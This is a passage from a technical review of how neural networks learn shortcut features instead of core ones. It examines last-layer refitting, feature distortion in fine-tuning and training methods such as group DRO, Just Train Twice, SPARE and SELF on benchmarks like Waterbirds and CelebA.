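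A network's representations don't always contain the core feature in full. Kirichenko and colleagues trained small networks from random weights on pairs of stacked pictures. The top picture, a handwritten 0 or 1, was the shortcut, and the bottom picture contained the core feature. When the shortcut predicted the training labels perfectly, worst-group accuracy was zero for every type of bottom picture. A new output layer could still recover the core feature when the bottom picture was a digit or a piece of clothing, but much less of it when the picture was a photograph of a car or truck. When 1% of the training examples were exceptions to the shortcut, a new output layer recovered the core feature well for all three types.

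### The late collapse, seen from the inside

Izmailov and colleagues used refitting to study the drops in accuracy late in training on CelebA and CivilComments. They gave each class equal weight in the loss, then compared the last checkpoint to the one that had the best worst-group validation accuracy. The table shows worst-group test accuracy.

| Benchmark and checkpoint | Original output layer | Refitted output layer |
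|---|---|---|
| CelebA, early stopping | 77% | 90% |
| CelebA, end of training | 46% | 88% |
| CivilComments, early stopping | 79% | 77% |
| CivilComments, end of training | 63% | 79% |

Between the two checkpoints, the features stayed about as useful while the original model's predictions got much worse. On CelebA, the original model lost 31 points and the refitted one lost 2. On CivilComments, where the model is BERT, the original lost 16 points and the refitted one gained 2.

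Izmailov and colleagues suggest that the network gives more weight to the shortcut late in training. Their result fits equally well with the account in the section on learning curves, in which memorisation lets the model drift towards the common class. Refitting on balanced groups would correct either problem, so it can't show which one occurred.

Group DRO is a training method that minimises the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss. On Waterbirds it scored 90.6%, compared with 68.8% for ordinary training. After the output layer was refitted, group DRO scored 90.0% and ordinary training 91.1%. Across six datasets, none of the methods designed to protect minority groups improved accuracy after refitting by more than one or two points. These methods seem to work mainly by producing a better output layer.

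### Where good features come from

High accuracy after refitting the output layer doesn't prove that the network learned the core feature during fine-tuning. Izmailov and colleagues fitted a Waterbirds output layer on a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.2%, compared with 92.9% after fine-tuning. A larger network with more pretraining scored 94.0% before fine-tuning and 94.3% after. Its pretraining data already included many of the Waterbirds species as classes.

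The first version of the paper by Kirichenko and colleagues reported poor results for ImageNet features without fine-tuning, so the outcome may depend on the details of the fit. Even so, Waterbirds is a poor benchmark for studying how fine-tuning affects the core feature, because pretraining supplies most of that feature.

On CelebA, the best network scored 88.3% without any training on the faces, and fine-tuning raised the best result to 92.2%. A ResNet-50 trained on CelebA from random weights reached about 86% after refitting, close to the 88% of a pretrained one. On Waterbirds, which has far fewer pictures, the network trained from random weights reached 56% and the pretrained one reached 94%.

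Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 models on each of these two benchmarks. Worst-group accuracy after refitting rose almost linearly with ordinary average accuracy for both transformers and convolutional networks, while weight decay and data augmentation made little consistent difference. They also tried to predict the shortcut from the features. On CelebA, where the shortcut is gender, it became harder to predict during fine-tuning in many of the models. A model can therefore rely on a shortcut without representing it more clearly than it did before fine-tuning.

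Refitting the last layer can also underestimate how much a network has learned. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) reports that networks sometimes discard useful attributes towards the last layer. Fitting a classifier to selected features from all layers gave higher worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

### How fine-tuning can distort pretrained features

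*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) shows that fine-tuning can damage pretrained features. The paper compares fine-tuning with linear probing, which freezes the pretrained network and trains only a new output layer on the same data.

A model with three weights can show the mechanism. Suppose the correct output is $2x_1 + 2x_2$, but $x_2$ is zero in every training example. Pretraining has produced one good feature, $b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$ with $b_1 = b_2 = 1$. The output layer multiplies this feature by $v$, which starts at zero.

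Linear probing changes only $v$, which rises to 2, and the model is then right for every input. Fine-tuning changes both $v$ and $b_1$, but never $b_2$, whose gradient is always zero because $x_2 = 0$. With squared error and very small steps, gradient descent keeps $b_1^2 - v^2$ at its starting value of 1 and stops when $v\,b_1 = 2$, so $b_1 \approx 1.60$ and $v \approx 1.25$.

| | Effect of $x_1$ on the output | Effect of $x_2$ on the output |
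|---|---|---|
| Correct rule | 2 | 2 |
| Linear probing | 2 | 2 |
| Fine-tuning | 2 | 1.25 |

The fine-tuned model fits its training data perfectly but underestimates the effect of $x_2$ by more than a third. Stopping earlier would make this worse, since the model's estimate of that effect is $v$, which climbs from 0 to 1.25 during training. Starting from the linear probe would prevent the problem, because with $v = 2$ there is no training error left for fine-tuning to correct.

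Kumar and colleagues proved a general version for two-layer linear networks with good pretrained features, when the test data vary in directions that the training data don't cover. They then examined ten shifts in real images, such as training on sketches and testing on photographs, or training on satellite pictures of North America and testing on pictures of Africa and Europe.

| Method | Average accuracy, same distribution | Average accuracy, shifted data |
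|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Linear probing, then fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Linear probing did better than fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifts. The two exceptions were test sets built to resemble the training data closely. The main experiments included one transformer, which was adapted to ImageNet. Its accuracy on artistic renditions of ImageNet objects was 52.4% after fine-tuning and 70.6% after linear probing. Early stopping didn't close the gap, even when the researchers used the shifted test data to choose the stopping point and learning rate. Fine-tuning then averaged 61.3% and linear probing 67.1%.

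The feature measurements support the mechanism less strongly. In the linear theory, features don't move at all in directions the training data lack. On one animal dataset, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar kinds of images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The features of shifted images moved less, as predicted, but only by about 11%. Starting from a linear probe had a much clearer effect, reducing both movements by a factor of almost 20.

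These results are consistent with those of Kirichenko and colleagues. In the small example, fine-tuning leaves $b_2$ intact, and a new output weight of 2 would give the right answer for inputs that contain only $x_2$. The same weight would give 3.2 instead of 2 for each unit of $x_1$, because fine-tuning has scaled up that part of the feature. The information is still there, but an output layer fitted to the training distribution no longer suits data from outside it. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted their new layer to examples from the failing group, while Kumar and colleagues used only the original training distribution.

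Freezing the features also does not protect a model when the training data contain a strong shortcut, because the new output layer can still learn to use it. This may be why Ghosal and Li's transformer did worse on Waterbirds with a linear probe than with full fine-tuning.

### Which layers carry the shortcut

Refitting divides a network into only two parts, the output layer and everything before it. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) divide it into six blocks. They train some blocks on clean data, where the shortcut is not predictive, and the others on skewed data.

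Two copies of the network train side by side from the same starting weights. At each step, one copy gets a clean batch and the other gets the skewed version of the same batch. After each step, the second copy takes over certain blocks from the first. Those blocks learn only from clean images, and the remaining blocks adapt to them while learning only from skewed ones. Swapping the roles gives the opposite combination.

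Let $e_{cs}$ be the error rate on clean test data of a network whose earlier blocks learned from clean data and whose later blocks learned from skewed data, and define $e_{sc}$, $e_{cc}$ and $e_{ss}$ in the same way. The shortcut raises the error by $e_{ss} - e_{cc}$. For the earlier blocks, the paper defines

$$\text{encoding} = \frac{e_{ss} - e_{cs}}{e_{ss} - e_{cc}}, \qquad \text{forgetting} = \frac{e_{sc} - e_{cc}}{e_{ss} - e_{cc}}.$$

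Encoding is the share of the extra error that disappears if the earlier blocks are trained without the shortcut. Forgetting is the share that remains even if all the later blocks are trained on clean data. Moving the boundary between earlier and later blocks back one block at a time shows how much each block adds.

The table gives these amounts, averaged over five runs, for DeiT-Ti, a small vision transformer fine-tuned from ImageNet weights. In the first dataset, CIFAR-10, the shortcut is a handwritten digit blended into the corner of a small photograph. Block 0 is the initial layer, blocks 1 to 4 are successive parts of the transformer, and block 5 is the output layer.

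| Block | Encoding: CIFAR-10 | Encoding: Waterbirds | Encoding: CelebA | Forgetting: CIFAR-10 | Forgetting: Waterbirds | Forgetting: CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 0.6% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 40.3% | 19.1% | 5.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 39.5% | 30.3% | 8.7% | 1.9% | 1.9% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 15.1% | 24.6% | 18.5% | 5.2% | 5.6% | 2.1% |
| 4 | 4.3% | 25.0% | 58.9% | 11.0% | 23.0% | 10.9% |
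| 5 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 7.2% | 80.6% | 68.6% | 84.7% |

Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that shallow layers mostly encode the shortcut and deep layers mostly forget the core feature. The claim about deep layers holds for all three datasets, but the claim about shallow layers depends on the shortcut. The network encodes the digit in its early blocks, the background across all blocks, and gender mostly in the last block before the output layer. Gender is harder to read from raw pixels than a digit in a fixed corner, so we would expect this pattern if the network encodes each shortcut at the depth where it can first recognise it.

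The output layer's share is the extra error that disappears when only the output layer learns from clean images. The earlier blocks must therefore still contain what that layer needs, so "forgetting" is a misleading name for this share. On Waterbirds, the shortcut raised the error from 2.0% to 19.9%, and the figures in the table imply that a clean output layer on top of the skewed blocks would bring it down to about 7.7%. This is in effect last-layer retraining by a different method, and the result is similar. A new output layer doesn't repair the remaining 16 to 32% of the extra error, depending on the dataset.

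No single block was responsible. On CIFAR-10, keeping one middle block of DeiT-Ti clean removed up to 49% of the extra error, and the six blocks' separate contributions to encoding added up to about 150%. When only one block was skewed, the other five compensated and the network had almost no extra error. A developer is therefore unlikely to find a single layer to repair. The experiments cover only images, and the shortcut gave the right label for at least 15 of every 16 training images (at least 127 of every 128 in the runs described here), so the results could differ for language models with weaker shortcuts.

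### Removing part of the fine-tuning update

Another way to look for the shortcut is to compare the weights before and after fine-tuning. Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, subtract the original value of each weight matrix from its fine-tuned value and break the difference into simple pieces by singular value decomposition:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{fine-tuned}} - W_{\text{base}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

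Each piece responds to one direction $v_i$ in the layer's input and adds to one direction $u_i$ in its output, with strength $\sigma_i$. The researchers kept the strongest pieces, deleted the rest and tested the model without further training.

They fine-tuned three language models with about 0.5, 1 and 7 billion weights on CivilComments, MultiNLI, duplicate questions and fact checking. On test sets with balanced groups, they measured the gap between majority and minority accuracy. In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, some degree of truncation shrank the gap by 23 to 68% while lowering accuracy by less than two points. The best results came from keeping only 5 to 20% of the pieces. (The abstract claims a reduction of up to five times on CivilComments, but 68% is closer to three times.)

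Sun and Troitskii propose that fine-tuning puts the main task into the strongest pieces of the weight update and the shortcut into the weaker ones. This could be right, since Qiu and colleagues found separate groups of neurons for the two features in small networks. A simpler explanation is that deleting pieces of the update moves the model back towards its state before fine-tuning, when it had not trained on the skewed data and was less likely to use the shortcut.

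Two controls count against the simplest version of that explanation, in which any move towards the original model is equally good and it doesn't matter which pieces are deleted. On CivilComments, deleting the strongest pieces made accuracy collapse faster than the gap shrank, and deleting pieces at random gave a result in between. Low-rank training with LoRA didn't reproduce the benefit at matched accuracy. The reported controls don't include the most direct test, which would be to multiply the whole update by a constant such as 0.5 and see whether the gap shrinks with as little loss of accuracy.

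The small loss of accuracy is also weaker evidence than it seems. On a test set split evenly between majority and minority examples, the gap can shrink at constant overall accuracy only if majority accuracy falls as minority accuracy rises. For example, if a model scores 91% on the majority and 71% on the minority, a 68% smaller gap at the same overall accuracy of 81% would mean scores of about 84% and 78%. The truncated model would then have lost seven points on majority examples. Partly removing a useful shortcut would have this effect whether or not the shortcut is in the weaker pieces.

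The film-review experiment gives an example of a return to the starting point. The researchers put a fixed marker at the beginning of every negative training review and none of the positive ones. In the test set, half of the reviews in each class carried the marker.

| Version of the 0.5-billion-weight model | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| Strongest 5% of the update kept | 0.87 | 0.04 |
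| Original model | 0.88 | About 0 |

Removing most of the update restored nearly all the original model's accuracy. Sun and Troitskii treat this as a boundary case that their account predicts, because they think the marker was the only signal fine-tuning could learn and the update therefore contained no separate task component to preserve. The words of the reviews still indicated the sentiment, but the marker predicted it perfectly, so there was little need to learn from them. Keeping the strongest 20% of the update shrank the gap by only about 24%, so in this case much of the shortcut lay in the stronger pieces.

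On the natural datasets, the gap shrank but accuracy stayed level, whereas both improved on the film reviews. Both patterns could come from a partial return to the original model. The original model was far more accurate than the fine-tuned one on the film reviews, so moving back toward it had to raise accuracy there. Sun and Troitskii acknowledge that they can't separate the two explanations for the natural datasets, and that each result may be a mixture of both.

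The method also partly depends on group labels, although it is described as "label-free." Truncating the update doesn't require them, but the researchers found the best amount to delete by measuring the gap, which does. Truncating only certain layers did not consistently locate the shortcut. In the smallest model, the later layers accounted for much of the effect on CivilComments, while in the largest, no single subset of layers did.

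### What a finished model can't show about its history

Refitting a finished model can give the same result for different training histories. Suppose refitting raises a model's worst-group accuracy from 46% to 88%. The model may have relied on the shortcut from its first updates and never made much use of the core feature, which pretraining had supplied. It may instead have used the core feature well for several epochs and then given it less weight. Or the features themselves may have got worse for a while and then recovered.

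The singular values also don't show when the update formed during training. A large component could have grown early, late, or gradually, because the final matrix contains only the sum of all the changes. Tsoy and Konstantinov write that the network first encodes the shortcut and then forgets the core feature, but "first" and "then" refer to the order of the layers, not to stages of training.

Izmailov and colleagues refitted the output layer at every checkpoint, for both ordinary training and group DRO, and found that training length had a relatively small effect on refitted accuracy. Together with their comparison of early and final checkpoints, this is the best evidence that accuracy can fall late in training while the core feature remains available to a refitted output layer. To find out when a model begins to depend on the shortcut, a researcher would also have to change the shortcut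 in the test inputs at each checkpoint and record how often the prediction changes.

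## Early stopping and methods that exploit the order of learning

If a model relies on a shortcut more at one stage of training than at another, a developer can try to stop when it relies on the shortcut less, or use an early checkpoint to find the minority examples and then train again. Most of these methods work only if the model learns things in a particular order, so trying them also tests the explanations in the earlier sections. The evidence dates mostly from 2019 to 2024 and comes from BERT and ResNet-50, so it may not carry over to larger language models.

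### Which checkpoint early stopping keeps

Early stopping keeps the checkpoint that scores best on a chosen measure. In the earlier example, ordinary held-out accuracy is higher for checkpoint B, even though B gets 40% of unseen minority examples right and checkpoint A gets 70%. Worst-group accuracy is higher for A, but the developer must know which group each validation example belongs to in order to calculate it.

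In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) measured how much those group labels matter. They took three methods that try to protect minority groups without group labels in the training data, and chose each method's stopping point and other settings once by average validation accuracy and once by worst-group validation accuracy. The table gives worst-group test accuracy.

| Method | Waterbirds, chosen by average | Waterbirds, chosen by worst group | CelebA, chosen by average | CelebA, chosen by worst group |
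|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| Just Train Twice | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

CVaR DRO minimises the loss on the fraction of examples that currently has the highest loss. Learning from Failure trains a deliberately biased model alongside the main one and gives more weight to examples that are hard for the biased model. Ordinary training, with its settings chosen by worst-group accuracy, scored 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA. All three methods scored lower than this when their settings were chosen by average accuracy. Choosing by average accuracy typically led to more epochs and a weaker penalty on large weights, both of which make memorisation easier.

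A small number of group labels was enough to tune Just Train Twice. It still reached 86.9% on Waterbirds with 119 validation pictures, about 13 of which would be water birds on land, and 82.2% on CelebA with 993, including about nine blond men. With so few examples, the standard error of a group's accuracy is over ten points, so these sets can only be used to rule out very bad settings. Halving the Waterbirds set again lowered the result to 76.0%.

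These validation sets may also be better than a developer would normally have. Sagawa and colleagues split each type of bird in the Waterbirds validation set equally between land and water backgrounds, and they warn that using the training proportions would make the choice noisier. With those proportions, the set's 1,199 pictures would include about 14 water birds on land instead of 133.

### What stopping early can and can't fix

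Early stopping can't help much if no checkpoint is good. When Sagawa and colleagues chose the stopping point and weight penalty by worst-group validation accuracy, ordinary training scored 63.7% on Waterbirds, 47.8% on CelebA and 66.4% on MultiNLI. These scores were only 1 to 7 points higher than those from training to the end with standard settings. By contrast, early stopping added 31 points in the CelebA runs of Izmailov and colleagues, which weighted the two classes equally. This fits the earlier explanation that the benefit of class balancing fades during training.

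Group DRO, which minimises the loss on the worst group, gives the model a stronger reason to learn the minority examples. It keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group and updates it according to that group's loss $\ell_g$:

$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\,e^{\eta_q \ell_g}}{\sum_h q_h\,e^{\eta_q \ell_h}}.$$

The method then multiplies each example's gradient by its group's weight. With a step size $\eta_q$ of 0.01, a group whose loss stays 2 points higher than another's gains about 2% in weight relative to that group at each update. After 100 updates, the ratio of their weights has grown by a factor of 7.4.

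In 2019, Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO helped much more when they also kept the model from fully fitting its training data. The table compares worst-group test accuracy for ordinary training and group DRO.

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the end, standard settings | 60.0% → 76.9% | 41.1% → 41.1% | 65.7% → 66.4% |
| Strong weight penalty | 21.3% → 84.6% | 37.8% → 86.7% | No benefit |
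| Stopped after 1 epoch (images) or 3 (text) | 6.7% → 86.0% | 25.0% → 88.3% | 66.0% → 77.7% |

After full training, both methods had fitted at least 99% of every training group, so no group had a high loss left for group DRO to correct. Group DRO still gained 17 points on Waterbirds, which suggests that the course of training had some lasting effect. But the results on CelebA and MultiNLI support the memorisation account.

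A strong regularization penalty or early stopping prevents the model from fitting every training example, and the training objective then determines which examples it gets wrong. Under the strong penalty, training accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group was 35.7% with ordinary training and 97.5% with group DRO.

Ordinary training did far worse on Waterbirds after one epoch than after 300. Its worst-group accuracy after one epoch was 7.1% on training pictures and 6.7% on test pictures, so the model had not yet learned to recognise these birds, let alone overfitted. A developer who stopped that early to avoid memorisation would have kept a model that relied more on the background, the more common class or both.

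Some ordinary overfitting remained even with group DRO and a strong penalty. On Waterbirds, the gap between training and test accuracy was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues compensated by adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size. With $C = 2$, this adds 0.27 to the loss for the smallest group (56 water birds on land) and 0.03 for the largest (3,498 land birds on land). Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%.

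The groups don't have to be exactly right. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with whether the person wore lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, which produced 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 78.9%, but ordinary training reached only 37.8%.

### Using early mistakes to find the minority

Just Train Twice needs no group labels for the training data. It assumes that a model learns the shortcut first, so that its early mistakes are mostly minority examples:

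1. Train a model in the ordinary way for a limited number of epochs.
2. Collect the training examples it gets wrong, known as the error set.
3. Add extra copies of those examples to the training data.
4. Train a second model on the enlarged dataset.
5. Choose the length of the first stage, the number of copies and the other settings by worst-group validation accuracy.

The best settings were 60 epochs and 100 copies on Waterbirds, one epoch and 50 copies on CelebA, and two epochs and six copies on the two text benchmarks. The table gives worst-group test accuracy, and the CivilComments results use the version with 16 overlapping groups.

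| Benchmark | Ordinary training | Just Train Twice | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 72.6% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 69.3% | 69.9% |

On average, Just Train Twice closed three quarters of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO. But the contents of the error sets show that the first model's shortcut explains only part of this. On Waterbirds, the published figures imply an error set of about 257 pictures with the following composition.

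| Group | Share of training set | Share of error set | Share after copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water birds on land | 1.2% | 19% | 16% |
| Land birds on water | 3.8% | 27% | 23% |
| Water birds on water | 22.0% | 53% | 48% |
| Land birds on land | 73.0% | 1% | 13% |

Copying the error set reduces the share of pictures in which the background matches the bird from 95% to about 61%. But more than half of the error set is water birds on water, where the background does match. The first model probably got these wrong because water birds are the rarer class. Removing them from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Replacing each picture in the error set with a random one from the same group lowered it only to 86%, so the benefit came mostly from the mix of groups rather than the particular pictures.

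The rare class dominates even more on CelebA, where blond people make up about 86% of the error set but only 15% of the training data. On CivilComments, toxic comments were about 8.5 times as common in the error set as in the training data, whichever identity group they mentioned. Civil comments that mentioned a group were less than a tenth as common in the error set as in the training data. We would expect this if the first model classified almost every comment as civil. Making six copies of nearly every toxic comment leaves about 1.3 civil comments for each toxic one, so Just Train Twice works much like class balancing on this dataset. Liu and colleagues note that simple class balancing does about as well as group DRO on this benchmark.

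MultiNLI's classes are the same size, so it is a better test of whether the method can find exceptions to a shortcut. On MultiNLI, the error set contained 67.1% of the worst group, compared with at least 87.5% on the other benchmarks, and the improvement was the smallest, at 4.7 points.

Another experiment suggests that correcting the shortcut isn't enough. Liu and colleagues used the true group labels to upweight only the examples on which the shortcut fails. This gave 75.9% on Waterbirds and 57.2% on CelebA, well below Just Train Twice. On CelebA, these examples include 71,629 women who aren't blond, so upweighting them makes the common non-blond class even more dominant.

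### When early mistakes mislead

On Waterbirds, Just Train Twice worked well when the first stage lasted 40 to 60 epochs, but worse when it was much shorter or longer. A model trained too briefly makes many mistakes unrelated to the shortcut, while one trained too long has memorised the exceptions, so they no longer appear in the error set.

The same problem arises if the developer keeps updating the error set during the second stage. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 88.6% when Liu and colleagues updated the set every 50 epochs, but 72.1% when they updated it every 20 and 77.1% every ten. Once the model fits an exception, the next update removes the extra weight from that example, even if the model has only memorised it.

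LaBonte and colleagues' falling curve on CivilComments contradicts the assumed order, yet Just Train Twice raised worst-group accuracy by 12 points on this benchmark. Class balancing may explain the difference. The first model in Just Train Twice trained on the natural class proportions, so its early mistakes were mostly toxic comments. LaBonte and colleagues used balanced batches, which make an early model less likely to classify every comment as civil, so its mistakes would be less useful for finding toxic comments.

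Extra copies can't protect the second model indefinitely either, because weighting doesn't change the maximum-margin solution. In their best Waterbirds run, Liu and colleagues combined the copies with a weight penalty 10,000 times the usual strength and chose the stopping point by worst-group accuracy. The run's success therefore depended on limiting memorisation as well as on finding the right examples.

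### Grouping examples by early outputs

Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, propose a method called SPARE that looks for groups within each class. It can therefore separate blond men from blond women without first having to distinguish blond people from everyone else:

1. Train in the ordinary way for one or two epochs.
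2. Within each class, cluster the examples by the model's outputs.
3. Give each example a weight that is higher the smaller its cluster.
4. Train on batches drawn according to those weights.

The method relies on a result about two-layer networks. Early in training, such a network behaves almost like a linear model, and each feature's contribution to the output grows steadily. Let $v_s$ and $v_c$ be the shortcut and core features, $n_c$ the number of examples in class $c$, $n_{c,s}$ the number of those with the shortcut feature, and $n_{c',s}$ the number in the other class with it. The ratio of the two contributions is then approximately

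$$\frac{\lVert v_s\rVert^2}{\lVert v_c\rVert^2}\cdot\frac{n_{c,s}-n_{c',s}}{n_c}.$$

If a shortcut is five times as large as the core feature and appears in 475 of 500 examples of one class and 25 of 500 of the other, the ratio is 25 × 0.9 = 22.5. The first update of the earlier two-feature model has the same ratio (0.45 to 0.02). The network therefore separates examples with the shortcut from those without it before it has learned much else. According to a second theorem, the shortcut continues to dominate on majority examples if it is much less noisy than the core feature.

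SPARE reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.6% on Waterbirds and 90.3% on CelebA, compared with 83.1% and 81.5% for Just Train Twice in the same comparison. SPARE needed little more computation than ordinary training, while Just Train Twice needed five to six times as much because it trains on extra copies of some examples.

The difference was larger on UrbanCars, where both the background and a nearby object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, predict whether a car is an urban or a country model. SPARE scored 76.9% and Just Train Twice 55.8%. Correcting for one of these shortcuts can make a model rely more on the other. SPARE avoided this because it found the minority groups more accurately and didn't have to weight them as heavily.

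Better grouping explains only part of the improvement on Waterbirds. When Yang and colleagues combined SPARE's groups with the copying step from Just Train Twice, worst-group accuracy was 86.2%, 3.1 points above the full Just Train Twice method. SPARE's own way of drawing batches added another 5.4 points. The experiment supports the idea that shortcuts appear early, but how a developer uses the groups matters at least as much as finding them.

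Yang and colleagues also used SPARE to look for an unknown shortcut in Restricted ImageNet, a collection of animal photographs. They inspected clusters from a few early epochs and found that the network associated green leaves with insects. They then labelled the backgrounds by hand and compared accuracy on the exceptions to this pattern.

| Method | Insects without the shortcut | Frogs that resemble the insect majority |
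|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.7% | 80.8% |
| Just Train Twice | 75.0% | 92.3% |
| SPARE | 92.9% | 92.3% |

Just Train Twice lost almost 17 points on insects, perhaps because its error set included unusual or mislabelled pictures. But the comparison favours SPARE, because SPARE's clusters determined which groups the researchers labelled. The improvement on frogs, from 80.8% to 92.3%, may also be small in absolute terms. All the reported frog accuracies are multiples of 1/26, and if the group has only 26 test pictures, the improvement is three pictures.

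SPARE also depends on group labels more than Yang and colleagues suggest. On the benchmarks, they chose the epoch for clustering by how well the clusters matched labelled validation groups. They also used different weight strengths on datasets with nearly identical cluster separation scores (0.757 and 0.758), although they say this score can set the strength without further tuning.

SPARE would probably fail if the model came to rely on the shortcut only late in training, as happened with the coloured pixel in some of Monin's runs, because the early outputs wouldn't yet reflect it. Weak shortcuts could also cause problems. In CivilComments, mentioning an identity group supposedly indicates toxicity, but more civil comments than toxic ones do so (90,337 against 17,784). Yang and colleagues tested SPARE only on convolutional networks for images, so it remains unclear how well it would work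 for a fine-tuned transformer.

### Disagreement between early and late checkpoints

LaBonte and colleagues developed a method in 2023 that can work whether the model relies on the shortcut more early or late in training. Selective last-layer fine-tuning (SELF) has four steps:

1. Train the model to the end, keeping a checkpoint from 10, 20 or 50% of the way through.
2. Run both versions on held-out examples and find those on which their predicted probabilities differ most.
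3. Obtain correct labels for between 20 and 500 of these examples.
4. Fine-tune only the output layer of the final model on them, with balanced classes.

A simple model shows why it doesn't matter which checkpoint relies more on the shortcut. Suppose the early checkpoint's score is 0.8 times the shortcut plus 0.2 times the core feature, and the final checkpoint has these weights reversed. If both features equal +1, as on a majority example, both checkpoints give a score of 1. If the shortcut is −1 and the core feature is still +1, the early score is −0.6 and the final score is +0.6. Swapping the checkpoints doesn't change the size of this difference. LaBonte and colleagues prove a general version, which assumes that both checkpoints have the same features and the same total weight on them. Disagreements provide no information about the shortcut if both checkpoints rely on it equally.

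They compared disagreements with other ways of choosing the held-out examples. The table gives worst-group test accuracy.

| How the held-out examples were used | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added to class-balanced training | 81.9% | 67.2% | 61.4% | 69.2% |
| SELF, random examples | 91.1% | 80.2% | 80.5% | 65.0% |
| SELF, early checkpoint's mistakes | 92.2% | 80.4% | 65.8% | 73.3% |
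| SELF, disagreements | 93.0% | 83.9% | 79.1% | 70.7% |

Randomly chosen examples worked almost as well as those chosen by disagreement on Waterbirds and slightly better on CivilComments. Most of the gain on these benchmarks therefore came from adjusting the output layer on unseen examples with balanced classes. This agrees with the earlier refitting experiments but gives little reason to think that the order of learning identifies especially valuable examples.

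On CivilComments, choosing mistakes was counterproductive even though it found many examples from the worst group. That group made up 37% of the early checkpoint's mistakes and 24% of the disagreements, compared with 7% of all held-out comments. But after fine-tuning, the model got only 1.1% of the selected mistakes right, compared with 58.1% of the selected disagreements. LaBonte and colleagues conclude that the output layer can't fit the mistakes without changes to the features. Some of the mistakes may also be mislabelled, and training on those could do harm.

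The MultiNLI result is harder to explain. Selecting the early checkpoint's mistakes worked best, yet the fine-tuned model got none of the selected examples right. The improvement can't have come from fitting those examples, although a small shift in the output layer might have helped other members of the group. Selecting disagreements beat selecting random examples by 5.7 points, but it beat class-balanced training by only 1.5 points, which is less than the standard deviation between runs.

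### Protecting features and discounting memorisation

Gradual unfreezing trains only the last layers at first, then unfreezes earlier ones in stages, so that large early errors don't disturb the pretrained features. Damage to those features is unlikely to be the main cause of failure on Waterbirds, since LaBonte and colleagues reached a worst-group accuracy of 92.6% by retraining only the output layer on held-out images with balanced classes.

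Memorisation-aware training, which Bayat and colleagues (2024) propose in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, addresses memorisation more directly. For each training example, it uses a prediction from a model that didn't train on that example. If this held-out prediction is wrong but the main model's is right, the main model may have memorised the label. During training, the method uses the held-out predictions to shift the main model's scores, so that the main model gains less from patterns those predictions already capture.

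The two-feature model shows how such a shift could work. Suppose the held-out predictions rely entirely on the shortcut and give the correct label a probability of 95% on majority examples and 5% on minority ones. Adding the logarithms of these probabilities to the scores changes the margins by +2.94 and −2.94. At zero weights, the main model's probability for the wrong label is then 0.05 on the majority and 0.95 on the minority. The first updates become

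$$\Delta w_s = 0.95(0.05) - 0.05(0.95) = 0, \qquad \Delta w_c = 0.2\,(0.0475 + 0.0475) = 0.019.$$

The gradient does not initially increase the model's reliance on the shortcut, so the model learns the core feature first. This advantage might not last in a network that can memorise. In a linear model, a fixed shift eventually acts like a weight on each example, which leaves the maximum-margin solution unchanged. If memorising the exceptions is easier than learning the core feature, the developer may still need early stopping or a strong weight penalty.
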